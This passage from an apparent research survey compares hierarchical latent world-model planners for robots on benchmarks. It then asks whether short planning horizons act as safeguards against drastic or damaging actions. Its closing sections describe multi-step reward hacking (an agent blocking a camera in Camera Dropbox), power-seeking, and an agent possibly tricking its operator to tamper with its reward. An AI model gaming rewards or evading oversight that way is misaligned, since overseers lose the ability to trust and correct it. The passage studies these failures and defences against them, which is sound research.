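| Push-T | 50 steps | 55% | 78% |
| Push-T | 75 steps | 17% | 61% |
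| Maze | 5–8 cells | 100% | 100% |
| Maze | 9–12 cells | 84% | 95% |
| Maze | 13–16 cells | 44% | 83% |

The flat planner on Push-T planned 25, 50 or 75 steps ahead to match the goal offset, so one plan could in principle cover the whole route, including detours. Its decline therefore has more to do with search and prediction errors than with stalling. It resembles the decline that Psenka and colleagues measured with long plans on the same task. HWM's lower level planned only 25 steps ahead at every distance, and its upper level planned at most five macro-actions.

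HWM's upper predictor is three times as large as the lower one, but size doesn't explain the gain. A flat DINO-WM with slightly more parameters than both levels of HWM together succeeded in only 35% of trials at 50 steps and 15% at 75.

The size of HWM's advantage in the maze is less certain. A flat PLDM planner reached 44% of the most distant goals in one comparison and 63% in a separate comparison of model sizes, and the paper does not explain the difference. HWM's advantage at that distance is 39 points using the first figure and 20 using the second.

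Compressing basic actions into macro-actions greatly improved planning in the mazes. When the upper level searched over complete lists of basic actions instead, its success rate fell from 95% to 52% at the middle distance and from 83% to 37% at the longest.

### A hierarchy that made planning worse

Adding an upper level to LeWM gave a very different result. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) kept the trained LeWM networks unchanged and added an upper predictor and an action encoder modeled on HWM's. The table shows the success of this combination, called Hi-LeWM, on Push-T, averaged over three random seeds of 50 episodes each.

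| Goal offset | Flat LeWM | Hi-LeWM, free search | Hi-LeWM, search near recorded movements | The same, with subgoals planned only once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 94.0% | 89.3% | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| 50 steps | 52.7% | 38.7% | 48.7% | 64.0% |
| 75 steps | 18.0% | 15.3% | 32.7% | 22.0% |

Flat LeWM's success rate drops steeply as goals get more distant, and planning further ahead with the same search size reduced success even more. At an offset of 50, planning 50 steps ahead instead of 25 cut success from 52.7% to 22.0%. At an offset of 75, planning 75 steps ahead cut it from 18.0% to 3.3%.

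The first version of Hi-LeWM did even worse, by 14 points at an offset of 50. To find out which level was causing the failures, the team replaced its subgoals with true future states from the recordings, and success at the same offset rose to 73.3%. The lower level could follow good subgoals, so the upper level must have been supplying bad ones.

The team then examined upper-level plans with two macro-actions. They compared the predicted latent states with the true ones in a recording, once using the macro-actions the recorded robot performed and once using those CEM selected.

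| Macro-actions | Error of the first predicted state | Error of the second predicted state |
|---|---|---|
| From the recording | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| Selected by CEM | 0.347 | 0.011 |

CEM found macro-actions that seemed to end almost exactly at the goal, with an error about 20 times smaller than the movements that really led there. But their intermediate state was four times as far from the true one. The search had optimized the wrong part of the plan because it was scored only on the last state, while the lower level receives only the first.

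This was possible because CEM could choose any 32 numbers as a macro-action, while the upper predictor had been trained only on macro-actions that encode real movements. Its predictions for other inputs are unreliable, and a thorough search tends to find the inputs with the best predicted results. Caselli and colleagues decoded the selected subgoals into pictures, which were blurred and did not show positions that the pusher and block could reach.

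The team fixed this by keeping the search close to real movements. They encoded action sequences from the training recordings into a bank of macro-actions, and CEM tried only small variations of these. Success rose by 10 points at an offset of 50 and more than doubled at 75.

Planning the subgoals only once, at the start of an episode, raised success further at an offset of 50 but reduced it at 75. A fixed list keeps the upper level from changing its route halfway, but it also leaves any errors in the list uncorrected. At the longer distance, correcting errors apparently mattered more than keeping to one route.

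These gains are probably somewhat too high, because the team tried eight planner settings for Hi-LeWM at each of the two longer offsets but fewer for flat LeWM, and reported the best result of each. On Cube, where flat LeWM hardly declines between offsets of 50 and 75, the free search did not hurt performance. At 75 steps, Hi-LeWM reached 66.7% without the repair and 69.3% with it, while flat LeWM reached 53.3%.

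HWM limits its macro-actions to the range seen in training and uses only four numbers for the arm, which may be why it avoided the worst of this problem. Using fewer numbers is not enough on its own, because a version of Hi-LeWM with eight instead of 32 did no better. HWM's Push-T model is also much larger than Hi-LeWM, which may also have helped.

### Predicting subgoals from demonstrations

HWM also did poorly in another group's tests. *FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on whole tasks instead of segments of a chosen length. On LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated kitchen tasks for a Franka arm, HWM succeeded in 5.3% of trials and a flat planner in 4.3%. In Basement, where a simulated four-legged robot must walk to an object in a real building's floor plan, HWM succeeded in 29.3% and the flat planner in 5.3%.

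FF-JEPA drops the upper-level search. Instead, a network learns from demonstrations, without action labels, which latent state usually comes next. It then predicts the next subgoal from the current camera image and the name of the task, so the robot needs no goal image, and CEM plans toward that subgoal. The better of FF-JEPA's two versions succeeded in 89.0% of trials on LIBERO-Goal and 90.7% in Basement. The LIBERO-Goal trials used different starting positions from HWM's, so the results are only roughly comparable.

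This planner can also stall by repeating the same subgoal. One version always predicts the same subgoal from the same image, so when the robot got stuck against a wall in Basement and the image stopped changing, the subgoal stopped changing too, and the robot stayed there. Most of that version's failures in Basement were of this kind. The other version picks its subgoals at random from those that seem plausible, and it usually ended up picking one that led the robot away from the wall. Its success rate was about nine percentage points higher in Basement, but lower on LIBERO-Goal and Push-T, where the randomness seemed to do more harm than good.

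### H-JEPA: a separate latent space for each level

A subgoal in HWM is a complete latent state that includes every detail the encoder records. For a walking robot, that includes the exact position of each leg, which hardly matters for crossing a maze. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gave each level its own latent space so that the upper levels could leave out such details.

The first level encodes camera images, and each higher level encodes every second latent state of the level below. In most of the experiments, one prediction covers 5 environment steps at the first level, 10 at the second and 20 at the third. All levels train together, each predicting its own future latent states. Details that change too quickly to predict over 20 steps only add to the error, so the upper encoders tend to drop them. In AntMaze, a maze with a simulated four-legged robot, the robot's position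 was easy to recover from the higher levels, but its leg pose became progressively harder to recover at higher levels.

The top level plans toward the goal, and the level below has to match the first predicted state. To compare the two, the program passes the lower level's prediction through the upper encoder E₂:

cost = ‖ E₂(ẑ⁽¹⁾) − z̃⁽²⁾ ‖²

Here ẑ⁽¹⁾ is the state the lower level predicts, and z̃⁽²⁾ is the subgoal the higher level sets. The lower level can choose any leg pose as long as the robot ends up in the right place.

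On AntMaze, a flat LeWM planner reached 18% of the goals and a three-level H-JEPA reached 73%. To test how much of this gain came from the better distance measure alone, Zhang and colleagues ran a flat planner that used the first level's predictor but scored its plans in the top level's latent space.

| Levels in the model | Flat planning, scored at the top level | Full hierarchical planning |
|---|---|---|
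| 2 | 31% | 39% |
| 3 | 22% | 73% |
| 4 | 27% | 63% |

A better score helped a little, but most of the gain required subgoals. Setting subgoals in a single shared latent space, as HWM does, was not enough, since the three-level H-JEPA succeeded almost twice as often as a three-level version of HWM. H-JEPA and HWM did about equally well on Push-T and in a four-room navigation task.

The team also examined why subgoals are easier to follow. Along expert routes in four environments, they measured how consistently the cost fell over time, where 1 means that it fell at every step. The values ranged from 0.48 to 0.75 when the cost was the distance to the final goal, and from 0.89 to 1.00 when it was the distance to the next subgoal, so the lower-level planner rarely had to move away from a subgoal to reach it.

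Models with more levels need longer training recordings. Each training clip must come from a single episode and span at least 16 environment steps for one level, 61 for three and 121 for four. Push-T episodes average 125 steps, so the three-level model had 58% as many training clips as LeWM, and the four-level model had 14%. Both performed poorly on Push-T, and the team thinks the shortage of clips is the likely cause.

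In the team's own tests, no robot has yet carried out H-JEPA's plans. The team used real-robot recordings only to compare planned arm movements with a human operator's. Because the scenes differed between recordings, the encoder at first captured the background but not the arm, so the team had to add a training term that makes it recover the action from two successive latent states.

### RS-JEPA: predicting where the lower level ends up

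HWM and H-JEPA predict what happens if the robot moves in a certain way. Neither predicts whether the lower-level planner will actually produce that movement. In RS-JEPA, He and colleagues replaced the upper-level world model with a "self-model", which predicts where the planner below will end up when it receives a certain subgoal:

P(z, g, k) ≈ median latent state that level k − 1 reaches when it starts at z and aims for g

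If an obstacle keeps the lower level from reaching g, an accurate self-model predicts a state in front of the obstacle. The upper level therefore scores the result it is likely to get and not the one it asks for. It searches for up to three subgoals g₁, …, g_M and minimizes

‖ ẑ_M − z_g ‖₁ + λ Σ σₘ,  with  ẑₘ = P(ẑₘ₋₁, gₘ, k)

The first term is the distance from the last predicted result to the goal. The second term penalizes uncertainty. It uses σₘ, the disagreement between five outputs of the self-model, which were trained on different samples of the data. The search describes each subgoal with eight numbers, and half of its first candidates come from a network that has learned which subgoals worked before.

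The self-model can't learn all this from demonstrations, because every demonstration reaches its goal. After training on demonstrations alone, it predicts that the lower level will reach any subgoal, including the final goal. The upper level therefore skips intermediate subgoals and passes the final goal straight down, so the hierarchy behaves like a flat planner. At this stage, RS-JEPA succeeded in 11.5% of trials on LIBERO-Long, compared with 11.6% for flat V-JEPA 2-AC.

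RS-JEPA gets the missing information by practicing. Each round has four parts:

1. The robot attempts tasks, and the program records the start, the subgoal and the actual result at every level.
2. The program adds each result a second time as if it had been the subgoal. An attempt to reach A that ended at B thus also teaches the self-model how to reach B.
3. The self-model trains on these records. The encoder and the basic predictor don't change.
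4. Once a level succeeds often enough at a set distance, the program adds another level above it.

The self-model has to be trained on the results of actual attempts. In one comparison, success on LIBERO-Long was 50.7% when the hierarchy practiced in the simulator and 31.3% when it practiced inside its own world model. The search favors actions whose results the world model overestimates, so the imagined attempts succeeded too often and the failures were missing from the self-model's training data.

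### How far a hierarchy can reach

He and colleagues prove how the reach of such a hierarchy grows with the number of levels. If the lowest level plans H actions, each upper level may use M subgoals and there are K upper levels, the planner reaches every goal that is at most

r = H · Mᴷ

steps away. The settings in the experiments were H = 8, M = 3 and K = 3, which gives 8 × 27 = 216 steps.

The proof goes up one level at a time. The lowest level can reach any goal within H steps. The level above can split a route of up to 3H steps into three pieces of at most H steps, which the lowest level can complete. An exact self-model predicts that the lowest level will complete them, so the plan has a cost of zero and an exact search finds it. The same argument then applies to the next level, with 3H in place of H.

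While the reach multiplies, the computation only adds up. One decision takes at most

K·N·I·M + N₀·I₀·H

predictions, where N and I are the candidates and rounds of each upper-level search, and N₀ and I₀ are those of the lowest level. The published settings give 2,880. A fourth upper level would raise this to 3,456 and triple the reach to 648 steps. A flat planner that scores by latent distance would need a horizon of 648 steps for the hardest goals at that distance.

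The theorem assumes that actions always have the same result, that the world model and the self-model make no errors, and that each search finds the best plan. A second theorem states that practice produces exact self-models within K rounds, but only if the robot tries every subgoal from every state in each round, which no robot can do.

The measured reach was shorter but also grew with each added level. The planning radius is the largest goal offset at which a planner still succeeds half the time. On LIBERO-Long, it was 27 steps for the lowest level alone and 61, 109 and 179 steps with one, two and three upper levels. Each added level multiplied the radius by about 1.9 on average, instead of 3. The lowest level alone could reach goals beyond its 8-step horizon because it replans along the way.

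### LIBERO-Long and the blocked drawer

LIBERO-Long consists of ten simulated kitchen and table-top tasks, many with two stages. The robot receives a written instruction, which a small network turns into possible goal states. He et al. ran all the planners with the same encoder and gave each the same number of practice episodes for training.

| Planner | Success | Planning radius | Predictions per decision |
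|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC, flat | 11.6% | 32 steps | 25,600 |
| HWM | 20.3% | 43 steps | 9,800 |
| H-JEPA | 24.0% | 65 steps | 12,090 |
| Metro-WM | 37.2% | 90 steps | 3,070 |
| RS-JEPA | 50.7% | 179 steps | 1,430 |
| Lowest level of RS-JEPA with subgoals from a demonstration | 61.2% | 221 steps | 1,150 |

Metro-WM retrieves its subgoals from a graph of recorded images. When given a goal image instead of an instruction, V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 13.1% of trials and RS-JEPA in 51.9%, so translating from language made little difference.

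When the team replaced the self-model with an upper-level world model like HWM's and kept the search and the amount of practice the same, success fell to 27.4%, so practice alone doesn't explain the gain. RS-JEPA's advantage over the flat planner was specific to long tasks. On LIBERO-Object, which needs few intermediate steps, it reached 62.3% and the flat planner reached 59.9%.

The team then compared the planners on a real arm, with goal images and 20 trials per task.

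| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | HWM | RS-JEPA before practice | RS-JEPA after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two cups | 13 | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| Open a drawer blocked by a cup | 3 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Take a cube out of a closed drawer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Put three objects on a plate | 2 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Put two rings on a peg in order | 2 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Insert a peg with a weakened arm | 3 | 3 | 4 | 11 |

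When a cup blocks the drawer, V-JEPA 2-AC heads straight for the drawer and stalls on the cup. HWM's upper level proposes a subgoal that the lower level can't reach while the cup is in the way, and the arm pulls the drawer against the cup. RS-JEPA sets the cup aside, then opens the drawer.

If the arm tries to open the drawer while the cup blocks it, the drawer stays closed. Once the self-model predicts this, the direct plan scores worse than one that moves the cup first. HWM's upper level has no record of the lower level's failures, so it can rate an open drawer as a good next subgoal even while the cup blocks it.

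RS-JEPA probably learned from human demonstrations to move the cup. Before the tests, people operated the arm by remote control to demonstrate each task 30 times, and a successful demonstration of this task has to clear the drawer first. Every planner started from these demonstrations, and RS-JEPA succeeded only 3 times before it practiced. It learned through practice when the step was necessary. The 20 trials also cover only four arrangements of the objects, so the difference between 4 and 12 successes is less reliable than it looks.

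The peg task tested whether the planner could adjust to a change in its own abilities. The team halved the size of the arm's movements and gave each planner two more rounds of practice. The physics of the scene stayed the same, so a world model had nothing new to learn, but the self-model had to learn that the lower level could no longer reach some of its former subgoals in time.

### Remaining limits

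Success still falls as goals get farther away. HWM's success rate on Push-T dropped from 89% at an offset of 25 steps to 61% at 75 steps. RS-JEPA succeeded in 55.3% of trials on the shortest LIBERO-Long tasks and 46.0% on the longest. The flat planner's success rate fell from 16.8% to 7.9% on the same tasks, so hierarchy raised success throughout but did not remove the decline.

RS-JEPA also needs about 10,000 practice episodes for each set of simulated tasks. The real arm used only 360 episodes for six tasks, plus the extra rounds for the peg, and a person had to put the objects back after each attempt. A trial on that arm lasts up to 30 seconds, so 10,000 trials could take more than 80 hours of movement. Without any practice, RS-JEPA loses its advantage, and on LIBERO-Long it trails HWM (16.8%), H-JEPA (20.8%) and Metro-WM (33.6%).

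All these planners depend on what their data cover. HWM's upper level for the arm learned from segments of at most four seconds, and H-JEPA had too few training clips on Push-T. Masip and colleagues point out that about half of their Basement recordings were collected with goals that include some of the test targets, which gave their world model an advantage on the test.

The self-model also predicts the median result, which can hide rare outcomes, and more data would not fix this. If the arm usually sets a glass down safely but knocks it over one time in ten, the median shows the glass standing. The uncertainty penalty may not detect the problem, since all five outputs can predict the same median. The subgoals are lists of numbers that the planner chooses while the robot is running, so a person who wants to check them first has to decode them into pictures.

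## Which drastic actions a short horizon rules out

The need for a detour can keep a short-horizon planner from drastic actions as well as from its goal. To force open a locked cabinet, a robot may first have to fetch a crowbar. Fetching it takes the arm away from the cabinet, so the camera image becomes less like the goal image. The planning horizon includes this setback but ends before the cabinet opens, so the planner rejects fetching the crowbar for the same reason that it fails to go around a wall.

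This argument is serious because such a stall persists even with perfect predictions, so a better world model alone would not lead the planner to choose the crowbar. Anyone can also look up the horizon in the program, whereas they would have to test for a learned tendency to avoid harm.

Work on power-seeking, the tendency of an agent to gather resources and options that help with many goals, suggests something similar. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith suggests that myopic agents are more likely than agents with longer aims to give up power once they have finished using it. Turner shows in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that how strongly an action seeks power depends on the discount rate, which sets how much later rewards count. In a simplified case where only the immediate reward counts, the action that gains the most power leads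 to the state with the most possible next states, and options that open up ten steps later don't count toward that power.

### A gate and a lever

For example, a robot might stand at position 2 on a numbered line, with its goal at 5. A closed gate between 2 and 3 blocks the way, and the gate opens when the robot reaches a lever at 0. Someone closed the gate to keep a dog off the road, so opening it is the drastic action.

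At each step, the robot can move one position left or right, or stay. The score is the distance from the plan's last position to 5. The search is exact, and the robot stays unless a plan scores better than staying, which scores 3.

| Planning horizon | Where a plan that heads for the lever ends | Its score | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | stays |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | stays |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | stays |
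| 4 | 2 | 3 | stays (tie) |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | goes to the lever |

The whole route takes 7 moves, but a horizon of 5 is enough to start the robot on it, because the horizon only has to reach the point where the robot is closer to the goal than when it started. If the lever is *d* positions behind the robot, reaching that point takes 2*d* + 1 moves: *d* to the lever, *d* back and one through the gate.

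The distance to the goal doesn't appear in this formula. If the goal were at position 500, a robot with a horizon of 5 would still go to the lever, so a distant goal gives no protection by itself. It could give some if the score were a latent distance that barely changes that far from the goal, because a gain of one position might then be too small to distinguish from the errors.

The horizon the robot needs also depends on the scoring rule. PLDM adds up the distance over all predicted steps, so steps spent walking away count against the plan, and the robot would need a horizon of 7.

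At a horizon of 4, the protection is fragile. Going to the lever and back scores the same as staying put, so only the tie-breaking rule keeps the robot in place. If someone bumps the robot to position 1, it goes to the lever, because four moves from there are enough to get through the gate. A robot that wanders could also reach position 1 without being bumped.

An imperfect search gives only a little protection here. Only one of the 243 possible five-step plans ends at position 3, but a search that drew 300 plans at random would find it about 71% of the time. A robot that replans gets another try every cycle, though longer detours are harder to find.

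With the lever as a subgoal, the robot opens the gate even with a horizon of 1, the shortest possible, because every step to the left now improves the score. It also does so if the score is the number of steps remaining to the goal, which learned scores for distant goals are meant to estimate. That number is 7 at position 2 and 6 at position 1, so walking away from the goal counts as progress.

Now suppose using the lever is the considerate solution, but the robot is strong enough to break the gate by driving into it. Breaking through takes the robot from 2 to 3 in one move, so a planner with a horizon of 1 does it immediately. A planner with a horizon of 7 would also find the lever route, but both routes end at the goal with the same score, which gives no basis for choosing the lever.

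A short horizon rules out plans that need preparation, including careful ones as well as drastic ones. In the tests by He and colleagues, when a cup blocked the drawer, the considerate solution required an extra step.

### Direct damage

The simplest way for a short-horizon planner to do harm is to push straight through whatever is in the way. Researchers have studied this kind of damage in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) includes a small grid world where the shortest path to the goal breaks a vase, but a longer route goes safely around it. In a test from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a box blocks the way, and the shortest path pushes it into a corner, where the agent can't get it out again.

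An agent with a long or short horizon may break a vase in its path if its reward covers only reaching the goal. A short-horizon planner may also be unable to go around the vase if the first steps of that route increase its distance to the goal.

Direct damage can be common when robots do household tasks in simulation. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) gave every simulated object a health value that falls when forces, heat or liquids exceed what the object can tolerate. The team tested GR00T, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, in 30 episodes per task. It opened a microwave door in 92% of episodes, but did so without damage in only 4%. For turning on a stove, the figures were 88% and 8%. The team designed most of its tasks to include a damaging shortcut, so damage may be more common in these tests than in an ordinary kitchen.

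In *RoboPRO*, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) tested three such models on 80 simulated tasks in kitchens and offices. They counted a collision if the robot moved a bystander object by more than 1 cm, turned it by more than 0.1 radians, or pressed on furniture with a sustained force above 10 newtons. In cluttered scenes, 32% to 45% of episodes included a collision. They point out that a robot that forces its way through a cabinet door gets a perfect score on the usual measure of success.

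Neither team tested a latent planner, so their rates don't apply to latent planners. But the damage they recorded didn't require long preparation, so a short horizon would not rule it out.

### Harm just beyond the horizon

A short horizon can also cause destructive moves that a longer one would avoid. Berliner (1973) named this the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*. Chess programs of the time searched a fixed number of half-moves (one move by one side) ahead and then evaluated the position. A program could insert delaying moves that pushed an inevitable loss past the end of the search, so the evaluation didn't count it.

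ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* retells an example from Berliner's doctoral thesis, in which Black's pawns are bound to capture a white bishop and the program searches about three half-moves ahead. A needless sacrifice can arise if White can attack Black's queen with a pawn. Black takes the pawn, White makes another move, and the search ends with the bishop still on the board. The program counts a lost pawn instead of a lost bishop, so it gives up the pawn. Black can still take the bishop on the next turn, so White loses 4 points instead of 3, using the usual values of 1 for a pawn and 3 for a bishop.

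A robot could make the same mistake if its score penalized a spill. It might jerk a tray to keep a cup from sliding off before the horizon ends, knock over something with a smaller penalty, and then lose the cup anyway. The chess example shows that the mechanism exists, but not how often robots would encounter it. A goal-image planner would postpone a loss only if that loss changed the predicted image.

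Harm can also become unavoidable before it comes within the planner's horizon. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call a state irrecoverable if no safety violation has occurred yet but every sequence of actions leads to one. Their example is a car too close to a pedestrian to stop in time. If a car needs four seconds to stop and its planner looks two seconds ahead, the planner may not predict the collision until it is too late to brake.

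Thomas and colleagues calculate how large a penalty must be to make every unsafe action score worse than a safe one:

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max

Here C is the penalty for each step after a violation, r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1. H* is the longest possible delay between entering an irrecoverable state and the violation. A longer delay requires a larger penalty.

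This result assumes that the agent takes all later rewards into account. If a planner adds up rewards over only the next few steps and has no estimate of what follows, a larger penalty may not help, because the violation may not enter the score until it is too late to avoid.

### Harm that accumulates

Some harm builds up over many small steps. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) describes a hypothetical self-driving car whose horizon is too short, so it learns to slam on the brakes just before each stop sign. This wears down the brakes and makes other drivers react defensively. A horizon that is too long can instead make the car drive far below the speed limit to prepare for intersections miles ahead.

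Replanning does not correct this kind of harm. If an arm scratches a table a little on every pass, every new plan starts with the existing scratches. They make all the plans look worse by about the same amount, so they hardly affect which one the planner chooses. The planner will accept another scratch as long as the penalty for it is smaller than the value of the progress it brings.

### What a goal image penalizes

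A goal image gives a planner some protection against visible damage. If the image shows a vase standing upright and the world model predicts that a plan will knock it over, the predicted latent state moves away from the goal and the plan scores worse. The planner can still choose that plan if it brings enough progress to outweigh the damage.

A score based on latent states may give small objects too little weight to reflect damage to them, as the Metaworld tests by Sakib and colleagues showed. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a model's latent states contained no recoverable information about the pusher or the objects. A score based on those states could hardly reflect damage to either.

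Other damage, such as a hairline crack, an overheated motor or a spill behind the counter, never appears in the image. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) notes that an agent may not observe its side effects, and that these often don't prevent the agent from completing its task. Even visible damage affects the plan only if the world model predicts it. A model trained on careful demonstrations may have had no examples of a breaking vase to learn from.

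A goal image can also reward the wrong action. If someone puts a cup on the table after the goal image was taken, the planner may treat pushing the cup out of the camera's view as progress, because that makes the scene more like the image. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a similar problem, in which an agent penalized for all change to the environment would also resist natural changes and the actions of others.

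Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) write in *JEPA-Shield*, a paper on parking with latent world models, that avoiding obstacles depends on physical motion and geometry, "not similarity to a goal image".

### Success rates and harm

Most experiments on latent planners report how often the robot reaches its goal. A failed run counts the same whether the robot stood still or broke something, so a low success rate at distant goals is not evidence of safety.

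Kim and colleagues tested a vision-language-action model on unfamiliar parking tasks and sorted the episodes into successes, unsafe episodes and safe failures. The model parked a car in 15.6% of episodes and a tractor-trailer in 3.1%. Both success rates are low, but 77.1% of the car episodes were unsafe, while 70.8% of the tractor-trailer episodes were safe failures.

Success and safety can also improve together. A planner that used a latent world model but aimed for a physical position parked the tractor-trailer in 60.4% of episodes and was unsafe in 34.4%. When Kim and colleagues added a check on every planned movement, success rose to 82.3% and they observed no unsafe episodes.

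Balaji and colleagues tested two policies on a real robot arm and found similar success rates but very different rates of unsafe behavior. The policy that learned from demonstrations collected without damage feedback completed 70% of its trials and behaved unsafely in 75%. The policy that learned from demonstrations the team had filtered to remove damaging episodes completed 75% of its trials and behaved unsafely in 15%.

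Failure can be more dangerous than success. In *RoboPRO*, the best model collided with something in 19% of single-skill tasks and 32% of tasks that combined several skills. Successful episodes with a collision made up 9% of the total in both groups, so the increase came entirely from failed episodes with a collision, which rose from 10% to 23%.

### Experiments that vary the horizon

Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, compared the safety of latent planning with CEM, MPPI and two versions of an optimization method at horizons of 10, 20 and 30 steps. A simulated robot drove toward a series of goals among hazard zones, and entering a zone ended the episode. Every planner was safer with a longer horizon, and violations at 20 and 30 steps were too rare to show which planner was safest.

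This is limited evidence against the idea that a short horizon makes a robot safer. Each horizon had its own world model, which could account for some of the difference, and each setting had only 30 episodes. The robot used distance sensors and a learned reward instead of a goal image. Above all, its planners had an explicit rule to keep away from hazards, and a longer horizon let them apply that rule earlier.

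Experiments with other kinds of robots show a similar pattern:

- In *Model Predictive Contouring Control for Collision Avoidance in Unstructured Dynamic Environments* (2020), a mobile robot avoided two pedestrians with horizons of 1, 3 and 5 seconds. A short horizon led to smaller safety distances.
- In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (2024), a simulation checked an arm's random actions and replaced risky ones. Looking one step ahead barely delayed the first collision. With five or more steps, the arm hardly ever hit itself or the table. It needed 2.9 steps on average to brake, which fits the argument by Thomas and colleagues that the horizon must cover the stopping time.
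- In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent with a horizon of 5 triggered its safety shield less often than one with a horizon of 1, and earned more reward. A horizon of 9 eventually gave the same performance as 5.

A longer horizon is not always safer, because prediction errors accumulate. In *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (2022), safety violations fell steadily as the horizon grew on an obstacle task, but on several other tasks they rose again at very long horizons. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) reports the best overall results at 25 steps; 1 step was too short-sighted and 50 was sometimes too cautious. That comparison measured success and reward, not harm. In *HumanHalo* (2025), a robot moving among people had a safety constraint based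 on where those people could go next. The robot remained safe at every horizon tested, and a short horizon only made it slower.

All these systems had some explicit safety provision, so the experiments show how far ahead a robot should look when its designers have told it what to avoid. They don't show whether a goal-image planner without such a provision takes more drastic actions as its horizon grows.

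A direct test would vary only the horizon, keep the world model, score and search effort fixed, and count damage separately from success. It would need one scene where the robot can remove a barrier only after a detour, and another where it can push straight through. If the gate example generalizes, the robot should start removing the barrier in the first scene once the horizon covers enough of the detour, but should cause damage in the second even at a horizon of 1.

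## Whether a planning failure can serve as a safeguard

A stall can block a drastic plan that needs preparation, but nobody designed it to do that. People who design a safeguard decide which harm it should prevent, test whether it does, and keep it when they improve the rest of the system. Engineers who find a stall look for its cause and try to fix it.

The cap of about 13 cm on each movement of V-JEPA 2-AC falls between these cases. The Meta team introduced it for accuracy, so any safety benefit is accidental too. But the cap is a number in the program that applies to every goal, so an engineer can find it, test it and decide to keep it. A stall depends on the combination of goal, score, planning horizon and scene, so no single setting controls it.

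### A short horizon chosen for safety

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that can act forever but is deliberately designed to plan only N steps ahead. It therefore never starts a plan to build new capabilities that would pay off only after more than N steps.

This design resembles a flat planner, except that someone chooses N with safety in mind. A designer who relies on a short horizon also has to control the score and the targets. In the gate example, a robot with a one-step horizon still goes to the lever if its score estimates the number of steps remaining, because that estimate takes later consequences into account. Boxed Myopic AI and MONA go further and change what the agent gains from a long-term plan.

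### Boxed Myopic AI

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent that gains nothing from power over the outside world. It is a reinforcement learner that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.

Time is divided into episodes of *m* steps. At step *j*, the agent chooses actions to maximize the expected value of

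rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + rₘ₋₁

where each r is a reward in the current episode. The sum contains no rewards from later episodes. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends first and all its remaining rewards are zero. The agent can influence the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then its rewards are final.

The agent also has to learn that its rewards work this way. It might instead come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, and that the operator could later be tricked into changing that number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two beliefs fit the evidence equally well.

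Cohen and colleagues deal with this by favoring world models that need little memory during an episode. A model that may use ℓ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, each extra cell divides the weight by ten. A model that tracks how the agent's words affect the outside world during an episode should need more cells than one that tracks only the room.

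Their main safety theorem concerns "benign" world models, in which an episode's rewards don't depend on outside events that the agent caused during that episode. As β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1. The theorem assumes that the true world is among the models the agent considers, and that every sufficiently accurate non-benign model needs more memory than the true one. A separate theorem shows that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor whom it consults while learning.

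The design requires the agent to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives, which no computer can do. The guarantee applies only in the long run, and Cohen and colleagues offer an informal argument for the early period. The agent also has an incentive to give convincing answers, which may be wrong. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen said that people could build a boxed agent of this kind, but that the sealed room would be inconvenient for some applications because the agent couldn't interact rapidly with the economy. A household robot could hardly work this way, since its job is to change things outside the box.

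### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a method that works with existing training techniques. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest sum of immediate and expected future rewards. MONA trains it to choose the action *a* in state *s* that maximizes

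r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's approval. The overseer judges how useful the action is likely to be later, without seeing what it leads to. The agent can thus learn long plans, but only those whose individual steps make sense to the overseer.

In a test called Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid has to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when a box falls in. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 points per step. It can cheat by pushing a box in front of the camera and then getting both boxes into the hole. Blocking the camera takes extra steps, which lose the agent a few hundredths of a point before it earns the extra point.

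*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final rates for a neural-network agent, using data that the original team published. With ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

A one-step agent without approval would have little reason to walk toward a box, because each step lowers its score and the reward comes later. It would fail for much the same reason as a planner facing a detour. Approval provides the missing guidance toward the box. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer optimization horizon to perform well, and the longer horizon made cheating more likely.

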